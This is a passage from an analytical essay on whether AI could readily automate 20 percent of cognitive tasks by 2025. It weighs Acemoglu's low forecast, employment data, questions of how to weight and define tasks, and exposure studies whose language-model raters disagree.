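The appendix derives the 10 percent from two older trends. Spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, which in GATE's equations implies that computers had automated about a tenth of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) found a net change of roughly 10 percent in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. Both trends ended before ChatGPT existed, and Davidson's 2020 weights leave out most of that automation. The main text of *GATE* describes a different method, which matches present-day spending on computing.

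GATE also assumes that the AI of early 2025 had added nothing to the 10 percent. The share stays at its starting value until effective compute passes a certain level, which under the default settings is almost five orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start of 2025. Letting AI use more computation while it works can close only about half of that gap. GATE's 10 percent therefore represents what decades of ordinary computing had automated.

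### Acemoglu's 5 percent

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and Nobel laureate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, over the following ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs:

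1. Tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP are exposed to AI.
2. AI can profitably automate 23 percent of those tasks, so it affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of the economy.
3. It cuts costs on the affected tasks by 27 percent on average.
4. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value added, after an adjustment for exposure.

Multiplying all four gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

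The 4.6 percent in step 2 is closer to Davidson's definition than the growth data are, because Acemoglu weighted tasks by their value and required automation to be profitable. But it covers physical work too. If cognitive tasks make up about three-fifths of all work, as Korinek and colleagues' scenarios imply, 4.6 percent of all work is at most 7 or 8 percent of cognitive work. Acemoglu's figure was a forecast for 2034, so it implies a lower share in 2025.

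The result depends heavily on the first two inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with different values and got a productivity gain ten times as large. The table compares their figures with those of Korinek and colleagues, whose definitions differ slightly.

| Estimate | Tasks AI affects | Share of those that AI takes on | Share of all work | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
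| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 30% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 3.1% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 13.4% by 2030 |

With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI would pass 20 percent within the decade. The formula therefore doesn't always give a low share, and the question is whose inputs better describe the AI of 2025.

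Acemoglu's estimates are dated in at least one respect. His figure for the share of tasks exposed to AI, 20 percent, comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. His figure for the share of exposed tasks worth automating, 23 percent, comes from work by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system before it saves anything. That share could well be higher for language models, which firms can rent cheaply.

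*contra acemoglu on ai*, a critical essay, makes the broader complaint that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could affect it. This is a fair objection to the 0.66 percent, since AI could raise productivity a great deal by speeding up science. It is a weaker objection to the 4.6 percent, because a discovery that makes everyone richer doesn't by itself increase the share of 2020's tasks that AI can do.

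Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay for *The Humanist Review of AI*, he still expected AI to replace less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. He thinks AI is far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs, and that firms will need to make many organisational changes before they benefit from it. His example is speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, yet consumers got almost no benefit from the technology for the next two decades. He blames corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

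The Dragon story is a good warning against equating a high test score with automation. But Acemoglu also describes AI's achievements in programming and radiology as confined to laboratory conditions, which was out of date for programming by 2026. Carollo and colleagues, who are cautious about almost everything else, say AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, citing coding tools used in AI research as an example. An estimate that stays near 5 percent while the technology changes this much needs new evidence for its inputs, but the essay relies mainly on the difficulty of adoption.

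### What employment can show

The clearest sign of AI in employment data is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who works at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, still saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which cited an interview with the *Washington Post*.

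The 19 percent is close to Davidson's 20 percent only by coincidence. It measures employment in one age group in certain jobs relative to other workers, while Davidson's figure measures tasks. A firm may hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to improve, before AI has taken over any of their work. AI can also take over work without reducing employment. If a clerk spends 10 of 40 hours a week on invoice coding and AI takes that over, a quarter of the clerk's working time has gone to AI, but employment stays the same as long as the firm gives the clerk other work.

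Even large-scale automation might therefore eliminate few jobs at first. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, where AI does or assists with nearly a fifth of cognitive work, employment in cognitive occupations falls by only about 4 percent by 2030. A loss of less than 1 percent a year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in hiring. In the extreme scenario, employment in those occupations falls by more than 20 percent and overall unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The job figures are good evidence that nothing like the extreme scenario had happened by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about whether AI had automated 5 percent of cognitive tasks or 15.

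### The reply from those who say 20 percent

People who think AI had reached the threshold can accept almost all of this. Output and employment depend on what AI has actually automated, not on what it could easily automate, and most US firms were hardly using it.

Timing also supports this reply. The models that did well on the tests in the previous section came out during 2025, some in its last months, so growth from 2023 to 2025 mostly reflects what firms did with earlier and weaker models. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change comes after 2027. Data up to mid-2026 can't show whether AI's economic effects will stay small or the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. Korinek and colleagues say the muted effects so far are consistent with both.

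A weakness of the reply is that "readily" includes a claim about profit. If AI could add the $10 trillion a year that Davidson associates with 20 percent automation, many firms were passing up a lot of money. Some delay is normal, since managers have other priorities and may not know what the newest models can do, but widespread failed attempts would suggest that the work was never readily automatable.

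The growth figures are strong evidence of how much AI was being used at the end of 2025, but only modest evidence of its capability. Growth in 2026 and 2027 will be better evidence of capability if firms make a real effort to automate. If productivity still grows at its usual pace despite that effort, that will count against the 20 percent view even for 2025, given Davidson's one-year allowance.

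## The view that no single percentage can be given

A sceptic can object that the share of cognitive tasks AI has automated depends on choices that no evidence settles, such as whether an hour of a nurse's work should count as much as an hour of a programmer's, or whether watching a patient's face is cognitive work. Two people could agree about everything AI could do in 2025 and still give different percentages because they made these choices differently. The objection applies both to people who put the share above 20 percent and to people who put it in single digits, since both assume that there is one share to estimate.

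*Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, comes close to this view. Its researchers score occupations by how well AI suits their activities but don't turn the scores into a share of the workforce affected. They think it is "much more meaningful to make relative statements about different kinds of occupations". Such scores can show that AI suits clerical work better than nursing, but not whether AI has automated 20 percent of cognitive tasks.

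### One workplace, four percentages

Suppose a clinic employs 25 people who all work the same hours. AI does 40 percent of the clerks' work and 20 percent of the programmers'. Half of the nurses' work is cognitive, and AI does 10 percent of that half.

| Workers | Pay each | Total pay | Pay for cognitive work | Pay for the work AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clerks | $40,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $160,000 |
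| 5 programmers | $120,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| 10 nurses | $80,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| All 25 | | $1,800,000 | $1,400,000 | $320,000 |

In hours, AI does the work of four clerks, one programmer and half a nurse, or 5.5 people. There are four reasonable ways to express that as a percentage:

- AI does 22 percent of all hours (5.5 ÷ 25).
- It does 27.5 percent of cognitive hours (5.5 ÷ 20).
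- It does 17.8 percent of all work weighted by pay ($320,000 ÷ $1,800,000).
- It does 22.9 percent of cognitive work weighted by pay ($320,000 ÷ $1,400,000).

The shares of hours are higher than the shares of pay because AI does the most work for the clerks, who earn the least. Leaving out physical work raises both shares, because it removes half of the nurses' work from the total but none of the work AI does. Davidson's method gives 22.9 percent, but dividing by the clinic's whole payroll would give less than 20 percent.

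Researchers also have to weight the tasks within each job. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) distinguishes a task's importance from the time it takes. Restarting a patient's heart is very important in nursing but takes very little of a nurse's time, so Davidson's method would give it very little weight.

The choice of weights can have only a small effect on the average. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) tests several weightings on a Civil Service job advert, assuming that adverts list the main duties first. Equal weights produce an average exposure score of 0.43. Giving each duty three-quarters of the weight of the one before it produces 0.44, and halving the weight each time produces 0.49. New weights change an average substantially only if AI does much more, or much less, of the tasks that gain weight than of the tasks that lose it.

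### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

Some of the work AI could do depends on software that nobody has built. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) examined how much this matters for exposure. They had seven AI models judge whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality, across 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. A general-purpose AI agent was enough for some tasks, while others also needed extra software, access to a firm's internal data or the ability to interpret images.

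The 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks in the second group half credit. When Mouchel and colleagues did the same, the version of their index adjusted to match actual use of Claude counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 study, but it counted more when they gave those tasks no credit. They concluded that "no data can settle" how much credit is right.

The same choice could decide whether the clinic reaches 20 percent. Suppose the 40 percent figure for clerks measures what AI could do, and half of that work requires connecting AI to the records system, which the clinic hasn't done. With full credit for that half, AI's share of cognitive pay is 22.9 percent. With half credit it is exactly 20 percent, and with none it is 17.1 percent.

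Davidson's definition doesn't require choosing a weight. The clerks' tasks count in full if the clinic could profitably build the connection within a year, and otherwise not at all. That may be hard to find out, but it is a question of fact. The objection is therefore stronger against exposure scores than against Davidson's threshold.

### Which countries, which year and how much counts as cognitive

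O*NET describes American jobs, but Davidson's threshold covers the world. Adding 40 farm workers in a poor country to the example shows the difference. They earn $5,000 each, half of their work is cognitive, and AI does none of it. AI's share of cognitive hours drops from 27.5 to 13.8 percent, but its share of cognitive pay drops only from 22.9 to 21.3 percent. Weighting by pay reduces the effect of including poor countries, though an estimate just above 20 percent for the United States could still fall below 20 percent for the world.

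The year matters less over a period as short as 2020 to 2025. If the programmers' pay rose by half while everyone else's stayed the same, AI's share of cognitive pay would fall only from 22.9 to 22.4 percent. Even Davidson's own model is described inconsistently, since the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* weights tasks by their share of output instead of pay. The two shares can differ for work that relies on expensive equipment, such as reading medical scans, because part of the output's value goes to the equipment's owner.

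How broadly "cognitive" is defined has a much larger effect. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe cognitive tasks as anything a remote worker with a computer could do, and assume that these account for half of all pay. Davidson's definition also includes a plumber's visual judgement, so part of almost every job counts. If AI could do cognitive work that earns 10 percent of all pay, that would be 20 percent of cognitive pay under Jones and Tonetti's assumption, but only 12.5 percent if cognitive work earned four-fifths of all pay.

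A broader definition could also include more work that AI can do, which would offset some of the fall in AI's share. But much of what it would add is second-to-second control of physical work, where the AI of 2025 was weak. In the clinic, if counting the nurses' observation and hand movements made 80 percent of their work cognitive, and AI did no more of their work than before, AI's share of cognitive pay would be 19.5 percent. Nobody has divided the world's jobs into cognitive and physical parts this finely, so Davidson's definition leaves room for disagreement.

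### The list of tasks changes

Calculating the percentage of tasks that AI has automated requires a list of tasks, and that list keeps changing. People now repair computers and enter data into spreadsheets, which nobody did a century ago. Jones and Tonetti deal with this by defining tasks so broadly that each has always existed, so inventions change how tasks are done but not the list. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

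That solution is harder to apply to Davidson's very small tasks. Checking whether a chatbot has invented a reference could count as a new task or as the old task of checking a colleague's draft, and the choice affects the percentage. Suppose AI takes over 16 of a clerk's 40 weekly hours, and the clerk fills them with new work. AI does 40 percent of the old work. Counting the new work as well raises the total to 56 hours and lowers AI's share to 29 percent, although AI does as much as before.

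AI's ability to do one task may also depend on whether AI already does "nearby" ones. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition of Davidson's report mentions this dependence, which his model does not include. AI can more easily choose the right account for an invoice that arrives as clean data from another automated step than for one that someone has to scan first. The share of tasks AI could automate may therefore be larger when firms automate whole processes than when they automate one task at a time.

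New tasks are a serious problem over decades but a small one over five years. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the census had added since 1940. At a steady pace, that comes to roughly 6 percent of employment every five years. If AI could do 20 percent of the work on the 2020 list and none of the new work, it could still do about 19 percent of the 2025 list. New job titles are only a rough guide to new tasks, and AI may have sped up their arrival, but the share of new work would have to be several times larger to change the answer much.

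### Cheap tasks lose their share of spending

Automation usually makes a task cheaper, and people often respond by buying more of it, but not enough to stop total spending on it from falling. How fast the task's share of spending falls depends on ρ, which measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. If output of the task doubles relative to the economy's total output, its share is multiplied by 2^ρ. The share falls by 29 percent with Davidson's value of −0.5, and by 80 percent with the value Jones and Tonetti use, which is equivalent to a ρ of about −2.3.

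The same thing seems to have happened with computers. The share of US private business income earned as a return on investment in computers rose to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even as computing power grew enormously. Anyone who measured automation by that share would conclude that it had declined.

Weighting tasks by current pay is even worse, because nobody earns anything from a task that AI has taken over completely. AI could take over half of all tasks and its measured share would still be zero. Davidson's fixed weights prevent this, and he notes that the economy keeps the gain in output even when spending moves to other tasks. But fixed weights get less useful over time, because the pay for a task in 2020 may eventually have little to do with its value.

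### Machines had already automated a lot

The percentage also depends on when the counting starts. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines had automated 33 percent of tasks in US private business by 1950, 72 percent by 2000 and 81 percent by 2023. The figures are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT list the tasks and judge how far each had been automated. The figures also include physical work and count every task equally.

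Even so, the figures show how much the starting year matters. People did 28 percent of the tasks in 2000 and 19 percent in 2023, so machines took over about a third of the tasks that people did in 2000 (9 ÷ 28). A count that started in 2000 and included every kind of machine would have passed 20 percent even without ChatGPT. Davidson's 2020 weights leave out tasks that machines already did by that year.

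In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report proposed repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to test how much the choice of year matters. The reviewer gave the example of machine translation. Translation may have had a low economic value by 2020 partly because software had made it cheap. With weights from 2000, translation would count for more, and AI's total share would be higher.

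An informal estimate from an online discussion of Davidson's threshold starts much earlier, with typewriters. It runs as follows:

1. Record-keeping made up a quarter to a half of cognitive work in 1900.
2. Americans bought about 100,000 typewriters a year, mostly for the people who would save the most time, so productivity in record-keeping grew by 1 to 2 percent that year.
3. Typewriters therefore automated about 0.5 percent of cognitive work in 1900.
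4. They accounted for about half of all such automation, which makes the total about 1 percent.

The estimate includes no calculation for 2024, but its author guessed that the same method would give something closer to 5 percent. The 1 percent and the 5 percent each measure automation in a single year, while Davidson's 20 percent is a running total, so the 5 percent doesn't support the single-digit view. At 1 percent of the remaining work each year, the total since 1900 would have passed 20 percent in the early 1920s. At 5 percent a year, it would pass 20 percent in less than five years. The method also counts productivity gains from any technology, not just AI, and it counts what people actually gained instead of what AI could readily do.

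### Which choices move the answer across 20 percent

Davidson's definition settles many of these questions by fixing the tasks, the year and the countries, and by weighting the tasks by pay. Someone else could reasonably choose a year other than 2020, but people who accept the definition are trying to estimate the same quantity, even if they can't measure it precisely.

Some percentages are still more plausible than others, despite the remaining ambiguity. If AI did a tenth as much in each of the clinic's jobs, the four percentages would range from 1.8 to 2.8 instead of from 17.8 to 27.5. Choosing between hours and pay, or between all work and cognitive work, could not raise the figure from 2 percent to 20. A rough range can therefore still be informative, especially if it is given with its definition.

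Using 2020 weights instead of current-year ones, or adding new tasks to the list, makes little difference for 2025. How broadly "cognitive" is defined and whether the estimate covers the United States or the world matter more, and either could move an estimate of 15 or 25 percent across the 20 percent threshold. How much credit unbuilt software gets could also do this, unless the estimate applies Davidson's one-year test.

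Two other choices can raise a low single-digit figure above 20 percent. One is counting automation by older machines, which Davidson's definition excludes. The other is counting what AI could readily do instead of what it has already done. Estimates of 2 percent and 22 percent may therefore both be right, depending on what they count.

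## Whether exposure studies measure automation

Exposure studies, which rate tasks from their descriptions alone, have recently estimated that AI could affect anywhere from under 3 percent to 57 percent of American work. The highest estimate would put AI well past Davidson's threshold and the lowest far short of it. Several of the studies start from the same list of O*NET tasks, and most of the gap arises because the researchers asked different questions about each task.

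### How researchers build an exposure study

Researchers write a rubric, a set of rules for scoring a task, and raters apply it to every task in O*NET. Having people rate nearly 19,000 tasks is slow and expensive, so language models now do much of the rating. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) puts the cost of a full run with three models at under $100.

The researchers then combine the scores into one share:

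share exposed = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

In the simplest rubrics, an exposed task scores 1 and any other task scores 0. Tasks can have equal weights, or weights based on the hours or pay that go to each one.

The choice of task weights often makes little difference to an occupation's score. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, got nearly identical scores for occupations whether they weighted tasks equally or by importance, frequency or relevance.

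### "GPTs are GPTs"

Most of this research builds on "GPTs are GPTs", a 2023 paper by Eloundou and co-authors, a team led by OpenAI. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality.

The rubric had three levels. A task could be unexposed, exposed to a language model alone, or exposed only with extra software built around the model. The half credit for extra software mentioned earlier comes from the team's preferred measure, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out:

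exposure = share exposed to the model alone + ½ × share that also needs software

One estimate is that 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely cited estimate of its kind. Both figures are shares of workers, so neither can be compared directly with a share of work.

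The headline figures do limit the average share of a worker's tasks that was exposed. The lowest possible average is 16 percent, which assumes that 19 percent of workers had exactly half their tasks exposed, 61 percent had a tenth, and the remaining 20 percent had none. If every group were instead at the top of its range, the average would be about 52 percent. The figures are therefore compatible with an average below or above the 20 percent threshold. Exposure is also a lower bar than automation, because halving the time a task takes is easier than automating it.

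Another weakness of the ratings, which Eloundou and co-authors acknowledged, was that the human raters mostly judged general activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga repeat the original study's example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions". For a casino cashier, this means handling cash, while for an online merchant it means confirming orders by email. GPT-4, which also rated the tasks, saw the job title but little else.

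Eloundou and co-authors also doubted, more fundamentally, whether jobs divide into tasks at all. A list of tasks may leave out unwritten knowledge that people need to do the job well. They wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown doesn't represent how people really work. Lund and colleagues complain that later studies tend to reuse the exposure scores without the warnings. Acemoglu's low forecast also relies on the scores.

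### What later studies asked

The highest recent estimate comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, part of the consulting firm McKinsey. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours. It compared what machines can do with the proficiency each activity requires, and included technology that had worked only in a laboratory. Robots account for 13 of the 57 percentage points. The other 44 come from "agents", a term the report applies broadly to any machine that does nonphysical work, whether or not it uses AI.

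The McKinsey estimate appeared on 25 November 2025, an almost ideal date for this question. Yee and colleagues counted only paid work, as Davidson did. But their estimate leaves out the cost and time of installing the technology, and they say adoption could take decades. Technology that has been demonstrated in a laboratory but that firms can't yet buy would count towards their 57 percent but not towards Davidson's 20 percent.

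*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools ready for use in firms and used a language model to identify the job skills each tool could perform. A skill counted as automatable if a language model could use some existing tool to do the relevant work. By that standard, AI could perform skills worth 11.7 percent of US pay, or about $1.2 trillion.

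This method can give too low a figure because it leaves out anything the best models could do that nobody had yet packaged as a tool, although a firm could often build the tool within Davidson's one-year allowance. It can also give too high a figure, since it counts a skill that a tool can perform in one occupation as automatable in every other, and it doesn't measure how well the tool works. Chopra and colleagues also don't make clear whether the 11.7 percent includes jobs in computing and technology, which they put at 2.2 percent. If it doesn't, the total is close to 14 percent.

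In their George Washington University working paper, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga returned to the question from 2023, whether AI could halve the time for a task. They split the answer into separate scales for how hard the thinking is, what physical contact the task requires, and which rules restrict it. The scale for thinking has five levels:

- The work is self-evident, such as copying a figure.
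- The worker follows a procedure that someone could write down in full.
- The worker has to use judgement, so two good workers might produce different results.
- Only a specialist could do it.
- The worker creates a new method that others can follow.

The study rates the AI of early 2026 as capable of the first three levels, which cover 94 percent of US labour time. The figure is that high because much physical work needs little deliberate reasoning. Only 44.7 percent of labour time is both within those levels and purely digital. Excluding tasks restricted by law or professional standards lowers the share to 40.2 percent. The drop is small because the study measures whether AI could help a licensed professional, and most rules limit who may do a task, not which tools that person may use.

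Both of these studies describe the United States. In *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026), a language model rated 18,797 tasks for each of 124 countries. A task counts as exposed in a country if available technology could credibly take over a non-trivial share of the labour it requires there. The share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China.

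The test is generous because "non-trivial" lets a task count in full even if people keep doing most of it. The *Atlas* also covers robots and ordinary rule-based software. AI plays an important part in only about 35 percent of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. Even the 61.6 percent for China is therefore not an estimate of what AI could automate there.

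The consulting firm EY used a much stricter test. According to *Fewer Than 3% of Work Tasks Can Be Simplified With AI* (Gaál, 2026), EY examined 18,796 O*NET tasks and found that in fewer than 3 percent of them AI could remove steps without raising the risk of errors. For many others, EY suggested stronger safeguards, new checkpoints or a redesigned workflow. A task can therefore fail this test even if AI does it well, because someone needs to add a check first. Davidson's definition gives firms a year to add such checks.

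The table sets these tests side by side.

| Study | What raters had to decide | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | Whether any existing technology has the proficiency required | US work hours | 57% (44% without robots) |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | What AI would need to halve the time taken | US labour time | 40.2% |
| Chopra and colleagues | Whether AI tools exist for the skills involved | US pay | 11.7% |
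| Garg and colleagues | Whether technology could take over a non-trivial share of the labour | Number of tasks, by country | 3.3% to 61.6% |
| EY, reported by Gaál | Whether AI can remove steps without more risk of error | Number of tasks | Under 3% |

The weights explain only a little of the spread. Yee and colleagues say that nonphysical work accounts for about two-thirds of US hours, and that about two-thirds of those hours need few social or emotional skills. That is roughly 44 percent of all hours. They put the same activities at about 40 percent of wages, so switching from hours to pay changes the figure by a few points.

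Changing the question can have a far larger effect. The George Washington results show this most clearly because they use the same tasks, ratings and weights throughout. The figure is 94 percent when the only question is whether AI could do the thinking, 40.2 percent when the task must be digital and free of restrictions, and 16.2 percent when AI is limited to self-evident work and written procedures.

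### One tax return, three verdicts

Dominski and colleagues use a tax preparer's main task, preparing returns for individuals and small businesses, to show why they split O*NET tasks into smaller steps. The steps below are theirs, but the percentages and verdicts are invented to show how the rubrics work.

| Step | Share of the task's time | Share of the task's time AI saves | Can AI finish the step without a person? |
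|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reviewing the client's documents | 25% | 15% | No |
| Computing taxable income | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| Entering the data | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Reviewing the return | 15% | 5% | No |
| Talking to the client | 20% | 5% | No |
| Authorising the return | 5% | 0% | No |
| Whole task | 100% | 60% | Yes for 35% of the time |

Under the 2023 rubric, the task is exposed because AI cuts the time it takes by 60 percent, which is more than half. The whole task counts as exposed, or half of it does if AI needs extra software and the researchers give half credit for such tasks. If AI cut the time by 45 percent, none of the task would count.

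Dominski and colleagues also ask whether AI could complete each step to a professional standard without a person. On that question alone, 35 percent of the task counts.

EY's test could give zero. A preparer typing in the figures may notice that a client who has always had income from a rented flat sent no documents for it this year. If AI enters the data, the missing documents may go unnoticed. The task would then fail the test until the firm added a check for them.

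Davidson's definition would give 35 percent if the firm could connect AI to its tax software within a year and make a profit. The cost of the extra check would reduce that profit but wouldn't disqualify the task. The same AI doing the same work could therefore be described as affecting all of the task, a third of it or none of it.

### Whether the raters agree

Different raters can reach very different totals even when they answer the same question. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave three newer language models the 2023 rubric and identical tasks. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57 percent. Northwestern University's article about the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, gives the range as 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as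 highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

A range of 14 to 51 percent is too wide to test a threshold of 20 percent. Other researchers are more positive about the method, though partly because they need less from it. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) used a completely different prompt about task features, such as how much unwritten knowledge a task requires, and the results still had a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 scores. Dominski and colleagues found correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between the task scores of three models.

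A high correlation means that raters put tasks in a similar order, but they can still disagree on how much AI can do. If one model gave every task twice the score that another did, their scores would correlate perfectly, though one might average 15 percent and the other 30. Dominski and colleagues found large differences in level between their models. These differences matter less for their study, which compares how much exposure rose in different occupations, but they matter a lot for the 20 percent question.

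The rankings in the study by Yin and colleagues barely correlated, so the order isn't always consistent either. The coarse rubric may be part of the reason, because a model using it has to put a whole task into one of a few categories. Dominski and colleagues averaged ratings of about five smaller steps per task, so a single doubtful judgement had less effect.

Some of the agreement also reflects the easy judgment that a language model can't do physical tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) finds that its exposure scores correlate with those from 2023 at 0.91 to 0.92 across occupations, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 when physical tasks are left out. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga could reproduce 81 percent of GPT-4's decisions about which tasks were exposed with one rule, which counts any task requiring contact with the physical world as unexposed. The 20 percent question depends on cognitive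 tasks, where the ratings agree much less.

Yin and colleagues, quoted by Northwestern University, also call it "circular" to have language models rate what language models can do. A model that overestimates AI's abilities will exaggerate exposure, and rerunning the old rubric on a newer model changes both the AI being rated and the AI doing the rating. The prestige of a job can also distort the ratings. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had to tell their models that dictating notes is simple work even when a surgeon does it.

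Replacing the models with people would remove the circularity, but the people would still be guessing from one-line descriptions. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, workers judged AI's actual answers.

### How quickly the ratings date

The 2023 scores apply to a model that could handle only text, and only about 2,000 words of it. Such a model could not review photographs of damaged property, but by 2025 the leading models could read images.

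Dominski and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such progress by having the same models rate 99,157 steps for each of four stages of AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, average exposure was about 12 for AI before ChatGPT, 27 for early chatbots, 36 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 45 for agents. They date the release of agents to May 2025 and their wide use at work to January 2026. Davidson's threshold concerns what AI could do, so the score for agents is the relevant one for the end of 2025.

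The choice of stage matters even more for rubrics with a cut-off. Between early chatbots and agents, average exposure rose from 27 to 45, but the share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8 percent to 41 percent, because many tasks had been just below 50. A rubric that counts a task only when AI halves the time it takes can show a similar jump after fairly modest progress, and can miss a lot of progress that falls short of the cut-off.

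The scores for these stages are still language models' judgements, and the models disagreed most about how much agents added. Of the three models, Claude scored the AI before ChatGPT lowest and agents highest, while GPT scored the AI before ChatGPT highest and agents lowest. The rise from 12 to 45 is good evidence that old ratings are too low, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

### The closest match to "readily automate"

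Dominski and colleagues come closest to Davidson's definition when they ask whether AI could finish a step without a person. They have each model answer twice, first for the technology alone and then with economic, regulatory and organisational obstacles included, and they keep the more cautious answer. The steps are small, as Davidson recommends. But the scores of 36 and 45 are averages of this rating and two others, one for time saved and one for whether people keep an advantage, so neither score is the share of work that AI could complete.

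Among the studies that report a share of work, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's comes closest. It separates thinking from physical work, weights tasks by time, and uses ratings from just after the cutoff. Its 40.2 percent figure needs two adjustments to be comparable with the 20 percent threshold.

The first is for the amount of work that AI takes over. If AI halves the time for a task, it does the equivalent of about half the task's steps. Halving the time for tasks that take up 40.2 percent of labour time frees 20.1 percent of labour time. The true saving could be larger, since the question was whether AI could save at least half the time. The estimate also allows for some checking of AI's output, because a worker who has to check it carefully may not finish in half the time.

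The second adjustment is to divide the 20.1 percent by cognitive work's share of all work. The narrowest reasonable definition counts only purely digital tasks, which make up 48.9 percent of labour time in the George Washington study. Yee and colleagues put nonphysical work at about 65 percent of hours. Davidson's broader definition could raise the share to roughly 80 percent.

It is also unclear which George Washington figure applies to 2025. The paper's text describes work that needs judgement as already within AI's reach, but one of its tables lists only self-evident and procedural work as within reach "now", with work that needs judgement projected to follow in about a year. The three rows below show the stricter reading, a middle case and the more generous reading.

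| Digital, unrestricted work AI can speed up | Share of all labour time | Time freed, as a share of all work | If cognitive work is 49% of all work | If it is 65% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures and simpler work | 16.2% | 8.1% | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| The same, plus half the work that needs judgement | 28.2% | 14.1% | 29% | 22% | 18% |
| The same, plus all the work that needs judgement | 40.2% | 20.1% | 41% | 31% | 25% |

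The estimate is below 20 percent on every base if AI could speed up only procedural work, and above 20 percent on every base if it could also speed up everything that needed ordinary judgement. The middle row, which gives 18 to 29 percent, fits the tests of AI's actual output better than either extreme, because in 2025 AI often produced usable work on tasks that needed ordinary judgement but also often failed.

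The *Iceberg* figure gives a similar result. It is already weighted by pay, so it only needs converting from a share of all pay to a share of cognitive pay. Its 11.7 percent of all pay is 23 percent of cognitive pay if cognitive work earns half of all pay, and 15 percent if it earns four-fifths. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both studies relied on language models to judge what AI can do. McKinsey's 44 percent of hours would be about two-thirds of nonphysical work, but that figure includes technology still in the laboratory and leaves out cost.

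None of these figures shows that firms could have automated the work profitably within a year. They are also based on the United States, and American ratings do not apply well to poorer countries. Garg and colleagues found that 43 percent of tasks in low-income countries were exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7 percent in high-income countries. A global figure would be somewhat lower than an American one, even if it were weighted by pay.

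The largest uncertainty is whether a task needs judgement or only a procedure. In the George Washington study, the models classified 18 percent of all tasks differently on this point, which was their most common disagreement about thinking. The distinction matters a great deal for the 20 percent threshold because it separates the top row of the table from the bottom one, although Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga say it hardly matters because AI can help with both kinds of work.

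## How much working time AI had taken over

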